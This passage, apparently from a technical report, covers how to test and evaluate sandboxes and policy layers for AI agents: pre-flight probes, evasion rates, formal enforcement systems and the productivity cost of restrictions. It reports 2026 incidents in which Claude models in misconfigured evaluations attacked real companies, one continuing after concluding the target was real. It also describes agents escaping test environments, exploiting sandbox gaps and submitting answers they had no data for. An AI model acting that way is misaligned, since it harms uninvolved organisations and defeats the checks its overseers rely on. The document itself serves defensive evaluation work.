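An operator can get better evidence by testing the sandbox just before the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests, called pre-flight probes, in Boundary-Bench, which measures how security restrictions affect coding agents' performance. The results would mean little if the restrictions were sometimes missing. The strictest of its three policies sends all network traffic through a proxy with a fixed list of permitted domains, makes most of the file system read-only, and removes the agent's administrator rights.

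The benchmark runs three kinds of probe in each new sandbox:

1. Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation and confirm that it fails.
2. Adversarial probes attempt to get round the limits, for example by having one program start another, and confirm that this fails too.
3. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work.

The direct probes alone would not reveal that a restriction applied to the first program but not to programs it started. A sandbox so broken that nothing could run in it would still pass both the direct and adversarial probes, so the benchmark also needs the enablement probes.

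To check the "closed workspace" profile, a harness could try to contact an outside server and write a file outside the workspace, then try both again from a second program. It would also confirm that the agent's code could read the sales records and save a small file in the workspace. The harness would run the agent's code in that sandbox only if every result was as expected.

If a required probe fails in Boundary-Bench, the harness discards the attempt, records an infrastructure error and creates a new sandbox. It also stops if it can't set up one of the restrictions. The probes finish before the agent starts, so a broken sandbox never counts as a failure by the agent. The harness then removes the probes' temporary files.

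The main experiment ran probes before each of its 6,408 scored runs under the two restricted policies, so automatic testing is practical for large numbers of short-lived sandboxes. A company would also need to limit retries. A new sandbox can fix a one-off fault, but if the configuration file is wrong, every replacement will fail the same way until somebody corrects the file.

### What probes leave open

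Probes confirm the restrictions the operator chose, which may be the wrong ones. Boundary-Bench lets agents read files anywhere because its file restrictions are meant to prevent tampering, not to protect secrets. A sandbox with passwords in a readable file could pass every probe. A fixed set of probes also can't cover every way to attempt a forbidden operation.

The test result can also go out of date. Davidovich and colleagues can test once because each run gets a new sandbox and the agent has no permission to change the controls. For example, the network proxy belongs to the administrator account, and a firewall rule blocks traffic that doesn't go through it. If a sandbox stays open for days, an operator might change its network settings after the test. The harness would then have to repeat the probes whenever the settings changed, or before each program. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly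 told designers to distrust shortcuts that rely on an earlier permission check.

Somebody outside the project should choose the sandbox tests and judge the results, although the tests have to run in the same environment as the agent's code. GitLab's guide includes a flow that prints evidence of what its sandbox permits, which can help honest developers find mistakes in their project's rules. But if the project's own image supplies the programs that run the test, an administrator shouldn't treat the printed result as proof. A more reliable network test would try to contact a server that the administrator controls, and that server would record whether the connection arrived.

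### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had attacked real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, each test asked Claude to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either of them knowing.

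The three incidents harmed three organisations:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. |
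| An internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. |

The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Only six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to these attacks. At that rate, an operator could look at a large sample of transcripts from a misconfigured environment and see nothing alarming, though the figure doesn't measure how often the network was open by mistake.

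These details come from Anthropic's own review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes its account to the company's post. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. The basic finding, that the network was open, contrary to the prompt, is more credible because it is embarrassing for Anthropic.

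The incorrect statement in the prompt did not close the connection, and it probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after concluding that its target was real. The research model stopped when it reached that conclusion, but it had already broken in. Anthropic now recommends that evaluators write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

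Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. One attempt to contact an outside server might have been enough if it came from a machine with an open connection. Anthropic traces the open connections to machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation, so a tester would have to probe every machine the agent could use, not only the one where it started.

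Enablement probes might also have helped. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Boundary-Bench uses these probes mainly to keep its results accurate, but a persistent agent may look for a forbidden route when a permitted one is broken. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it.

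### Anthropic's changes after the incidents

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. A model may find escape routes that a fixed set of probes would miss. But the test could cause an escape, so Anthropic says it should take place without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

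Anthropic's internal evaluations now also have a monitor that operates during the run. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or aggressively probes the sandbox boundary, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could catch a setting that changes after the initial checks or an opening that those checks missed, although the monitor is a classifier and will sometimes make mistakes. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

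A check of the sandbox settings would probably have found nothing wrong in two other incidents from the same summer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The sandbox was configured as the institute intended, so the remedy would have been narrower access or closer monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Probes can only test escape routes that somebody has thought of, so protection against an unknown flaw depends on stronger isolation or a second barrier outside the sandbox.

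## What tests against evasion show

Pre-flight probes check a sandbox against operations that a tester listed in advance. A test against evasion covers the whole policy and measures how often somebody who wants a forbidden effect gets it. It also has to measure how often the policy gets in the way of honest work, so the tester needs two rates:

evasion rate = harmful attempts that achieve their effect ÷ all harmful attempts

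false-block rate = legitimate requests denied ÷ all legitimate requests

Neither rate means much alone, because a policy layer that denies everything has an evasion rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%. Both rates also depend on which cases are tested. The invented sales policy has a false-block rate of 80% on the five requests in the earlier table only because the table uses four of them to illustrate denials.

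### Who plays the adversary

The easiest way to test a policy against evasion is to run a fixed list of harmful requests. A tester can rerun the list after every policy change or use it to compare two products. But a fixed list doesn't simulate a person or model that reads a denial and tries something else.

Many policy layers give reasons for their denials so that an honest agent can recover, but a hostile agent gets the same information. Even a well-meaning agent may keep looking for another way to finish its task, so a test with an adaptive adversary is closer to real use than one whose adversary does not adapt.

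In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. The evidence comes from Gray Swan Arena, a public platform where people attack AI agents to find their weaknesses. The attacks on 50 agents had a reported success rate of 100% and produced 60,000 policy violations, or about one in every 25 chats. These attacks mainly tested whether models resist malicious instructions, so the rates don't apply to a policy layer.

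The 100% and the one in 25 presumably count different things. The higher figure would be the share of targets that somebody eventually broke, and the lower one is a rate per chat. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Even if each independent attempt has only a 4% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once within 25 attempts and a 98% chance within 100.

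Under fixed rules, by contrast, the same request in the same state always gets the same answer, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating it and has to find a new one. A useful report on a policy layer would give the number of different requests, the number of attempts each adversary had, and the information returned with each denial. The rate limit in the sales policy wouldn't slow this search, because denied requests use no tokens.

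Between 15% and 50% of the attacks in the arena also worked on other models, so testing a new product against a fixed list of old attacks can catch known weaknesses but can't rule out others.

### Microsoft's 26.67% and 0.00%

Microsoft compared its Agent Governance Toolkit with written instructions in what it describes as an internal evaluation of 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. According to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the toolkit's README gave a violation rate of 26.67% when a prompt stated the rules and 0.00% when the toolkit enforced them. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a post from April 2026, gives the first figure but not the second.

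The test seems to come from an earlier project. The PyPI description of *Agent Control Plane*, an open-source package, reports the same two percentages from 60 prompts with the same split. The package's code is in an account under the name Imran Siddique, whom Microsoft identifies as the toolkit's creator. The harmful prompts are 15 direct requests for forbidden operations, 15 attempts to override the agent's instructions, and 15 attempts to mislead it with a false context. Both the prompt-only version and the enforced version allowed all 15 valid requests.

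A rate of 26.67% could be 12 violations in 45 prompts or 16 in 60. It is probably 12 in 45, because Microsoft says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded.

Neither the post nor the package description defines a violation, although both refer readers to a separate account of the method. A violation could mean that the model agreed to delete a table, issued the command to delete it, or actually deleted it. If the testers counted agreement in the prompt-only version but only completed actions in the enforced version, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of enforcement. Neither page names the model that produced the 26.67%, and another model might do much better or worse.

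A bigger problem is that the 0.00% was almost inevitable if the prompts asked for operations that the policy already banned. Suppose a policy forbids deleting database tables, and a prompt asks the agent to delete one. Clever wording may get the model to attempt the deletion, but the engine checks only the operation against the rule and denies it. Fifteen prompts that request the same deletion under different pretexts therefore amount to one test of the engine. Such a test usefully confirms that the software applies its rules, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules cover everything harmful.

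A harder test would start with harmful effects, including some that an agent can cause with permitted actions. In an example from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a policy lets an agent read a database and post messages on Slack, and the agent posts the customer list in a public channel. The toolkit checks each action separately and allows both. A tester would miss this serious leak by counting broken rules instead of leaked data.

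The toolkit's audit log wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened afterwards. A tester has to inspect the database, files and messages directly. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can narrow the gap in the rules, since its policies can take earlier tool calls into account, but testers still need to check outcomes.

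Microsoft concludes from the 26.67% violation rate (12 of 45 prompts) that nobody should treat a model's obedience to instructions as a security boundary. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 42%. The evidence is good enough for this modest conclusion, because even 15% is far too high for a security control.

### What zero failures can support

A result of zero also has a margin of error. Let p be the true evasion rate. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

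(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Attempts without a failure | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 45 | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if none of 60 attempts evades the controls, the true evasion rate could be as high as 5%. Only 45 of Microsoft's 60 prompts were harmful, so the rate there could be as high as about 6.7%. The evidence on false blocks is weaker, because with only 15 valid requests, the true rate could be as high as nearly one in five.

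These figures also hold only if the attempts are independent. If the 45 prompts asked for only ten different operations, the test would amount to only ten independent trials of a deterministic engine. The bound would then rise to about 26%, and repeating the whole list would not lower it.

The bound also applies only to attempts drawn from the same mix as the test, and running more cases doesn't change that. An attacker looks for one request that works and then uses it, rather than picking requests at random. Three thousand clean results from a fixed list are good evidence about similar requests, but they don't bound the success of an attacker who studies the policy.

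With Claude Code's auto mode on, planted instructions never succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three models. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the success rate across all three is about 0.14%. That is higher than the 0.09% that succeeded without the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the classifier helped.

### Attacks that use only permitted tools

In their February 2026 study of the Model Context Protocol, Felendler and colleagues counted harmful outcomes as well as broken rules. They built a server for a database of users and the doors each user could open. The server offered tools for running queries, managing users and granting access. The agent wrote programs that called these tools, and the programs ran in an isolated environment.

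The researchers chose four attacks, one for each phase: finding tools, writing code, running it and handling the results. For each attack, they changed only the part of the server that the attacker would control and kept the agent, its task and the other tools the same. An attack succeeded if the agent ran unintended queries, got stuck in an endless loop, made unauthorised changes, or returned wrong results while reporting success.

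In one attack, a user asked who had access to a particular door, and the agent returned the people who didn't. In another, it returned the doors that a different person could open. Both answers came from valid queries to a database the agent was supposed to use. A third attack kept the agent writing programs that were certain to fail, and the fourth was meant to make it create an administrator account with full access.

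Isolation did not stop the attack that reversed the answer, because the attack stayed inside the sandbox. Felendler and colleagues report that it triggered no defence at the execution stage. Their environment still needed stronger isolation and network controls for production use, which would help against programs that try to reach the host's files or send data out. Those controls wouldn't stop this attack, because no sandbox setting can distinguish a correct query from a reversed one when both use the same permitted tool.

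Some of the sales policy's other controls would work better against the endless loop. A cap on the number of rounds, like Agentao's, would end it, and a rate limit would reduce the resources it used while it ran. Neither would prevent the two wrong answers, because each needs only one short program.

The success rates were consistent across GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the researchers conclude that the attacks depend mainly on the design of the system. Two models from one company are weak evidence for that, and both are now old, so a current model might detect more of the manipulation. The finding about isolation is more robust because it depends on what the sandbox permits rather than on how easily the model is misled.

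A policy that permitted the query tool would have allowed both wrong answers. If Microsoft's testers had faced these two cases and counted only denied operations that got through, they would still have reported 0.00%.

### Conformance tests and fuzzing

Microsoft also offers evidence that doesn't involve an adversary. A conformance test checks whether software behaves as its specification requires. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes nine files of such tests, one for each specification, and three levels that a developer can claim. The lowest level, Baseline, includes these requirements:

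- The software intercepts every tool call before it runs.
- The same input and policy always produce the same decision.
- An error during evaluation leads to a denial.
- A lower-level policy can't weaken a denial from a higher-level one.

These are the right properties for an enforcement point, and a failed test identifies the requirement that the software breaks. But the tests can't show that the specification covers everything an operator cares about, or that an operator has connected the software properly. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files. The dashboard then shows the agent as "governed" while the toolkit allows every action, even though the code could have passed the tests in all nine files.

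The interception requirement covers only tool calls, so, like most harness checks, it doesn't control what a program does once it is running. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends using containers and network rules beneath it.

Developers run the tests for their own claims and link to the results. Some of Microsoft's own entries seem to claim a higher level than their tests support. The Standard level covers six specifications, but Microsoft lists its .NET version at that level with tests for only two, and its TypeScript version with tests for three. A buyer should check the individual results before relying on the level.

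Fuzzing feeds software large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other faults. Microsoft's launch post reports continuous fuzzing and more than 9,500 tests across the toolkit. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that no human tester would think of, such as a malformed policy file that crashes the engine. A fuzzer can detect a crash automatically, but it can detect an unintended permission only if somebody has written down what the operator intended.

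Most tests of software aren't attempts at evasion, so the large counts of passing tests can't be used as n in the 3/n formula either. For example, 9,000 passing tests don't show that the evasion rate is below one in 3,000.

### What FORGE guarantees

Formal methods can cover all cases of a certain kind instead of a sample. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, February 2026) introduced FORGE, which keeps a graph of everything that may have influenced an agent's next action. The graph links each message, tool call and tool result to later events that may depend on it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases.

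Suppose the sales agent reads a spreadsheet from an outside company, then reads private customer records, and finally tries to contact a server. A policy in the style of FORGE, with invented names, could include these rules:

```
Outside(e) :- FromStranger(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Outside(f).
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).
Deny(a) :- NetworkRequest(a), Outside(a), Private(a).
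```

The left side of each rule is true if everything on the right is true. The second rule applies to its own results, so an event counts as influenced by outside text no matter how many steps separate them. The last rule denies a network request only if it depends on both outside text and private data.

Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives one definite answer for any finite set of facts, which avoids the problem of rule languages too powerful to analyse. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through planted instructions, FORGE was about as secure as a system that tracks information flow and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

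FORGE's guarantee holds only if the system intercepts each action before it has any effect, the facts in the graph are accurate and complete, and the policy expresses what the user wants. The first two conditions are hard to meet when an agent runs code. If FORGE observes only the tool call that starts a Python program, the graph contains one event for a program that might read twenty files. The decision would follow correctly from the recorded facts, but they would omit most of what the program did.

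### What Tether guarantees

Tether tries to supply the missing facts. As Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, explain, it handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so changes don't yet reach the real files. A proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
2. It records the program's system calls.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
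4. It checks these actions against the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Caper also runs commands on a trial basis, but it leaves the decision to a model. Tether uses a deterministic policy based on labels. Let σ(x) be the label on the contents of file x, such as "public" or "sensitive", and let ⊔ pick a label at least as strict as both of the labels it joins. Copying file x to file y sets

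σ(y) = σ(x) ⊔ loc(y)

where loc(y) is the label of the folder that contains y.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because copying the inventory changed the file's label. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of temporary files. Sistla and colleagues argue that AWS's monitor, and others that record past events but don't label files, can trace such copies only over a fixed number of steps.

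System calls don't show exactly which data a program used, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first. This avoids missed flows but causes false blocks, for example when a program reads a sensitive file and then writes an unrelated log that the agent later needs to upload.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that a denial changes no labels and that no combination of rules can bypass a required policy. An operator can also try to prove a property of a particular policy, such as that the agent can't access the network after reading a sensitive file. Such a proof holds for every sequence of actions, so the 3/n bound from testing doesn't apply.

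But the proofs are about the 11 abstract actions, which Tether has to infer from system calls. If Tether missed an upload, the policy couldn't block it. The proofs don't cover this inference, so Sistla and colleagues tested it with fuzzing. They assume that the Linux kernel, the tracing, the disposable file layer, the proxy and Lean itself work correctly.

They ran Tether on two benchmarks for coding agents, with one policy for all tasks:

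| Benchmark | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | In-scope attacks blocked | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

Other researchers built both benchmarks, which makes this a better test than one in which the designers write their own attacks. However, the last two columns cover only "in-scope" runs. They leave out runs that involve systems Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background services, although Tether can detect and block contact with them. They also leave out attacks whose harm lies only in their meaning, with no forbidden movement of data. Felendler and colleagues' reversed query would probably be out of scope for both reasons. Any 3/n bound would have to use the number of in-scope attacks, not the 344 harmful runs in the table.

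The forms of assurance complement one another, but they all depend on the actions reaching the enforcement point:

| Evidence | What a good result establishes | What the enforcement point must do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's harmful prompts | the software blocked these 45 | receive every operation |
| Conformance tests | the software met its specification in the tested cases | load the policy and receive every tool call |
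| Fuzzing | the generated inputs exposed no fault that the fuzzer could detect | run the same code that the fuzzer tested |
| FORGE | each decision follows from the rules and the recorded facts | intercept every action and record its causes |
| Tether | the policy satisfies the properties proved in Lean | trace the program and infer its actions correctly |

### Testing one rule at a time

These evaluations don't show which rules in a policy like the sales agent's prevent harm, because none of them separates the effect of a language, length or rate rule from that of other controls. Microsoft's prompts differ in how they try to persuade the agent, not in which rule they test. Sistla and colleagues used the same policy throughout, and Felendler and colleagues varied the attack.

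An ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system and measure the difference, is a more suitable design. PyPI's description of the Agent Control Plane mentions one and lists seven configurations, but gives no results. For the sales policy, a tester could run the same harmful and legitimate tasks under all four rules, then repeat them with one rule removed. The resulting rise in the evasion rate would show how much evasion that rule prevents, and the fall in the false-block rate how often it blocks legitimate tasks.

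A test of these rules has to let the adversary adapt, or it will overstate how well they work. Suppose a fixed list contains 50 harmful programs in Bash and 50 in Python. A rule that bans Bash would block half of them. But Guo and colleagues' translations show that the same harm is often possible in both languages, so an adversary who could rewrite the programs might still do almost all of the same harm. The test would also overstate the effect of a length cap if the list contained long programs that an adversary could shorten or split.

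Single prompts, each in a new session, can't test a rate limit, because the sales agent's token bucket is full when a session starts and the limit never blocks the first request. The tester has to give an adversary a whole session, or several agents at once, and measure how much harm they do before the limit or a person stops them. Each session counts as one trial, so 60 clean sessions support no stronger claim than 60 clean prompts, even if the sessions contain thousands of requests.

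## What the restrictions cost in useful work

A false-block rate counts denied requests but doesn't measure how much work is lost. An agent that can't use Bash to count the rows in a file can do it in Python a few seconds later, while one that can't download a package may spend an hour looking for another copy and then fail. To measure the work lost to a policy, a researcher has to run the same tasks with and without it.

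Davidovich and colleagues did this for sandbox restrictions in Boundary-Bench, the benchmark that uses pre-flight probes to test each sandbox. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing set of technical command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a database or repairing a code repository. They tested twelve models, each paired with a harness, such as Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for the GPT models.

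Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The second level removed the administrator rights. The third, which drew on a NIST catalogue of security controls, also limited the agent to 205 internet domains and let it write only in its workspace and some temporary and cache folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary system errors when an operation failed.

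### Success and cost under the strictest level

Under the strictest level, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all twelve pairs, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows four of the pairs, including the extremes.

| Model and harness | Success, all 89 tasks | Cost, all 89 tasks | Success, 82 solvable tasks | Cost, 82 solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | +167.3% | 81.7% → 79.3% | +68% |
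| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | +29% | 82.5% → 79.3% | +24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | +16.0% | 69.5% → 57.3% | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | +21.4% | 72.4% → 58.9% | +20% |

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least but its cost rose by far the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and nearly the largest drop in success. An operator therefore can't choose a model for a restricted environment based only on its score without restrictions.

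Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest level. Six require the agent to write to a folder that the policy makes read-only, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which isn't among the 205 allowed domains. The researchers found a working solution to each of the other 82, so those were still possible. On those 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and individual pairs lost between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

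Stronger agents generally lost less. The five pairs with the highest unrestricted success on the solvable tasks lost between 2.4 and 9.7 points. Of the other seven, six lost between 10.9 and 13.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 4.1.

Removing administrator rights accounted for most of the drop, lowering average success on the solvable tasks from 72.5% to 66.9%. The network and file restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points. They might have had a larger effect if the researchers had applied them first, because tasks that had already failed without administrator rights couldn't add to the drop. The list of allowed domains was also broad, and included the main sites for downloading software packages. The "closed workspace" profile in the invented sales policy has no network access at all, so it could reduce a coding agent's success much more.

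### Workarounds, timeouts and wrong answers

The agents seldom gave up when they hit a restriction. Most of the added failures were runs that used up their time or finished with a wrong solution:

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
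| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

To see how the money was spent, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest restrictions. The success rate stayed at about 84% on a task that involved compiling the C compiler CompCert, but fell from 90% to 29% on one that used the machine-learning library Caffe. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks.

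The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds. When an approach was blocked, the agent built the tools it needed from source code or looked for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so an operator pays the extra cost whether or not the workaround succeeds.

Agents also wasted effort on connections that could never succeed. Runs that hit a blocked website averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that tried to use missing administrator rights averaged 1.4 denials. By a rough count, 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked. Some of these were probably automatic retries by package installers. Rex's error messages name the refused action, and a similar message listing the permitted sites might have saved some of this effort, but Boundary-Bench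 didn't test this.

For an operator, a wrong answer can be worse than a timeout because it may go unnoticed. In the impossible task that needed a file from Hugging Face, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset. Thirteen runs under the strictest level still passed, because the benchmark checked only whether the answer file contained the right number. In one run the researchers describe, the agent never obtained the dataset but submitted the exact figure, possibly from memory of its training data. With a different dataset, the user might have received a made-up number.

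### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, which is a script known to work. The researchers ran these scripts under the strictest level and found that 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks the script failed, but the researchers could write a different solution that obeyed the restrictions. This simple test predicted where the agents would struggle:

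| | Reference solution works (50 tasks) | Only a new solution works (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success without restrictions | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success under the strictest level | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Average cost compared with no restrictions | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks in the second group accounted for 83.5% of the added failures. These tasks weren't simply harder, since success rates without restrictions were similar for the two groups.

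An operator could run a similar test without a benchmark by rerunning programs that the agent has already run successfully, this time under the proposed policy and on a copy of the data. If a program fails, the agent will need a workaround for that job. In the sales example, the 11,400-character program that merges twelve tables would exceed the length cap, and the operator could decide whether to raise it before anyone lost work.

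Boundary-Bench is good evidence that restrictions reduce the useful work agents can do, but the size of the reduction may not carry over to other work. All the tasks come from one benchmark, and many involve installing software, which a sales agent rarely needs to do. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little. Results also depend heavily on the harness. With no restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. Five of the benchmark's checkers were too strict about where a solution had to be, which slightly exaggerates the reported losses. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiments.

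The benchmark also measures how much the restrictions reduce success but not how much security they provide, so its results don't show whether the protection is worth losing 7.4 points of success. It did not test any rules on language, code length or rate. Banning Bash would presumably reduce these agents' success a lot, since they work through a command line, but the size of that drop can't be estimated from these results.

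### Rules fitted to each task

Restrictions may interfere less with useful work when they match the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Progent* that their rules on tool calls left agents about as useful as before. The rules cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. When under attack, agents could complete more tasks with the rules than without them, because the planted instructions no longer diverted them.

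Progent gets this result by changing the policy during the task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that permit only the tools and arguments the task seems to need, then proposes new rules as the agent learns more. Software compares the old and new policies mathematically. Somebody has to approve any update that permits something the old policy didn't, while other updates take effect at once. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which should help limit approval fatigue.

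In the main experiments, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Because the agent always received the extra permissions it asked for, this was a hard test of security but a lenient test of usefulness. In a separate comparison, agents completed fewer tasks under a policy that stayed fixed from the start. The sales policy is also fixed, as were the restrictions in Boundary-Bench, whose designers deliberately didn't add domains for particular tasks.

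AgentDojo's tasks involve sending messages, making payments and booking travel through named tools, so a rule can list the few calls a task needs. It's much harder to list in advance everything a program will need to compile a database.

In CaMeL, another design from 2025, one model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text such as emails. The software that runs the program tracks which values came from untrusted sources and can check them against a policy before each tool call. A planted instruction can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step.

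This separation makes agents less useful because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. Davidovich and colleagues summarise CaMeL's results as a drop in success of several points and 2.8 times as many tokens. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest. They extended CaMeL to groups of agents and tested it with five models. The loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and it was modest for the strongest. This agrees with the pattern in Boundary-Bench, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policy rules switched on, so they measured only the loss caused by the separation.

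### A model that checks every action

Having a second model check each action can use far more computing than a written rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The simplest agent called its tools directly. Another version added a planning step and a verifier, a model that compared each proposed action with the company's procedures. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it up to three times. A success counted as safe only if the agent followed every procedure, such as checking the customer's identity.

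| Model | Setting | Success, without → with the verifier | Safe success, without → with the verifier | Tokens with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B | shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B | shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

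The verifier at least doubled token use but made few of the successes safe. In the shop, the agents usually broke the rules by inventing customer details to pass the identity check. The verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer, which may explain why it allowed this. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that would reject any identifier the agent hadn't obtained from an earlier tool call, but didn't test it.

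Agents rarely recovered after a rejection, with rates from about 21% down to almost zero, but they usually failed without one too. Runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool failed succeeded 18.7% of the time. The rejections therefore seem to have reduced success only slightly. Most of the extra tokens came from running the planner and verifier at every step, since a version whose verifier didn't have the company's procedures used nearly as many.

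We can infer little from these results about how much useful work is lost to a language or length rule, which can be enforced without a model. Both models were also small, and stronger ones might respond better to a rejection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it.

### The time a check takes

Fixed rules take very little time to evaluate. According to the developers' figure reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the Agent Governance Toolkit's rule engine completes 99% of checks in under 0.1 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 605 programs that the sales policy permits in an hour would take about 0.06 seconds. Even if each check took 100 times longer, the total would be only about six seconds an hour. The developers' figure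 wouldn't include the time to start a sandbox or wait for a person's approval.

Rules about past events can take longer to evaluate, but AWS records how long AgentCore spends on them, so an operator can measure the delay on real traffic. For most policies, the work lost after a denial will probably matter far more than this delay.

### Trying out a policy before enforcing it

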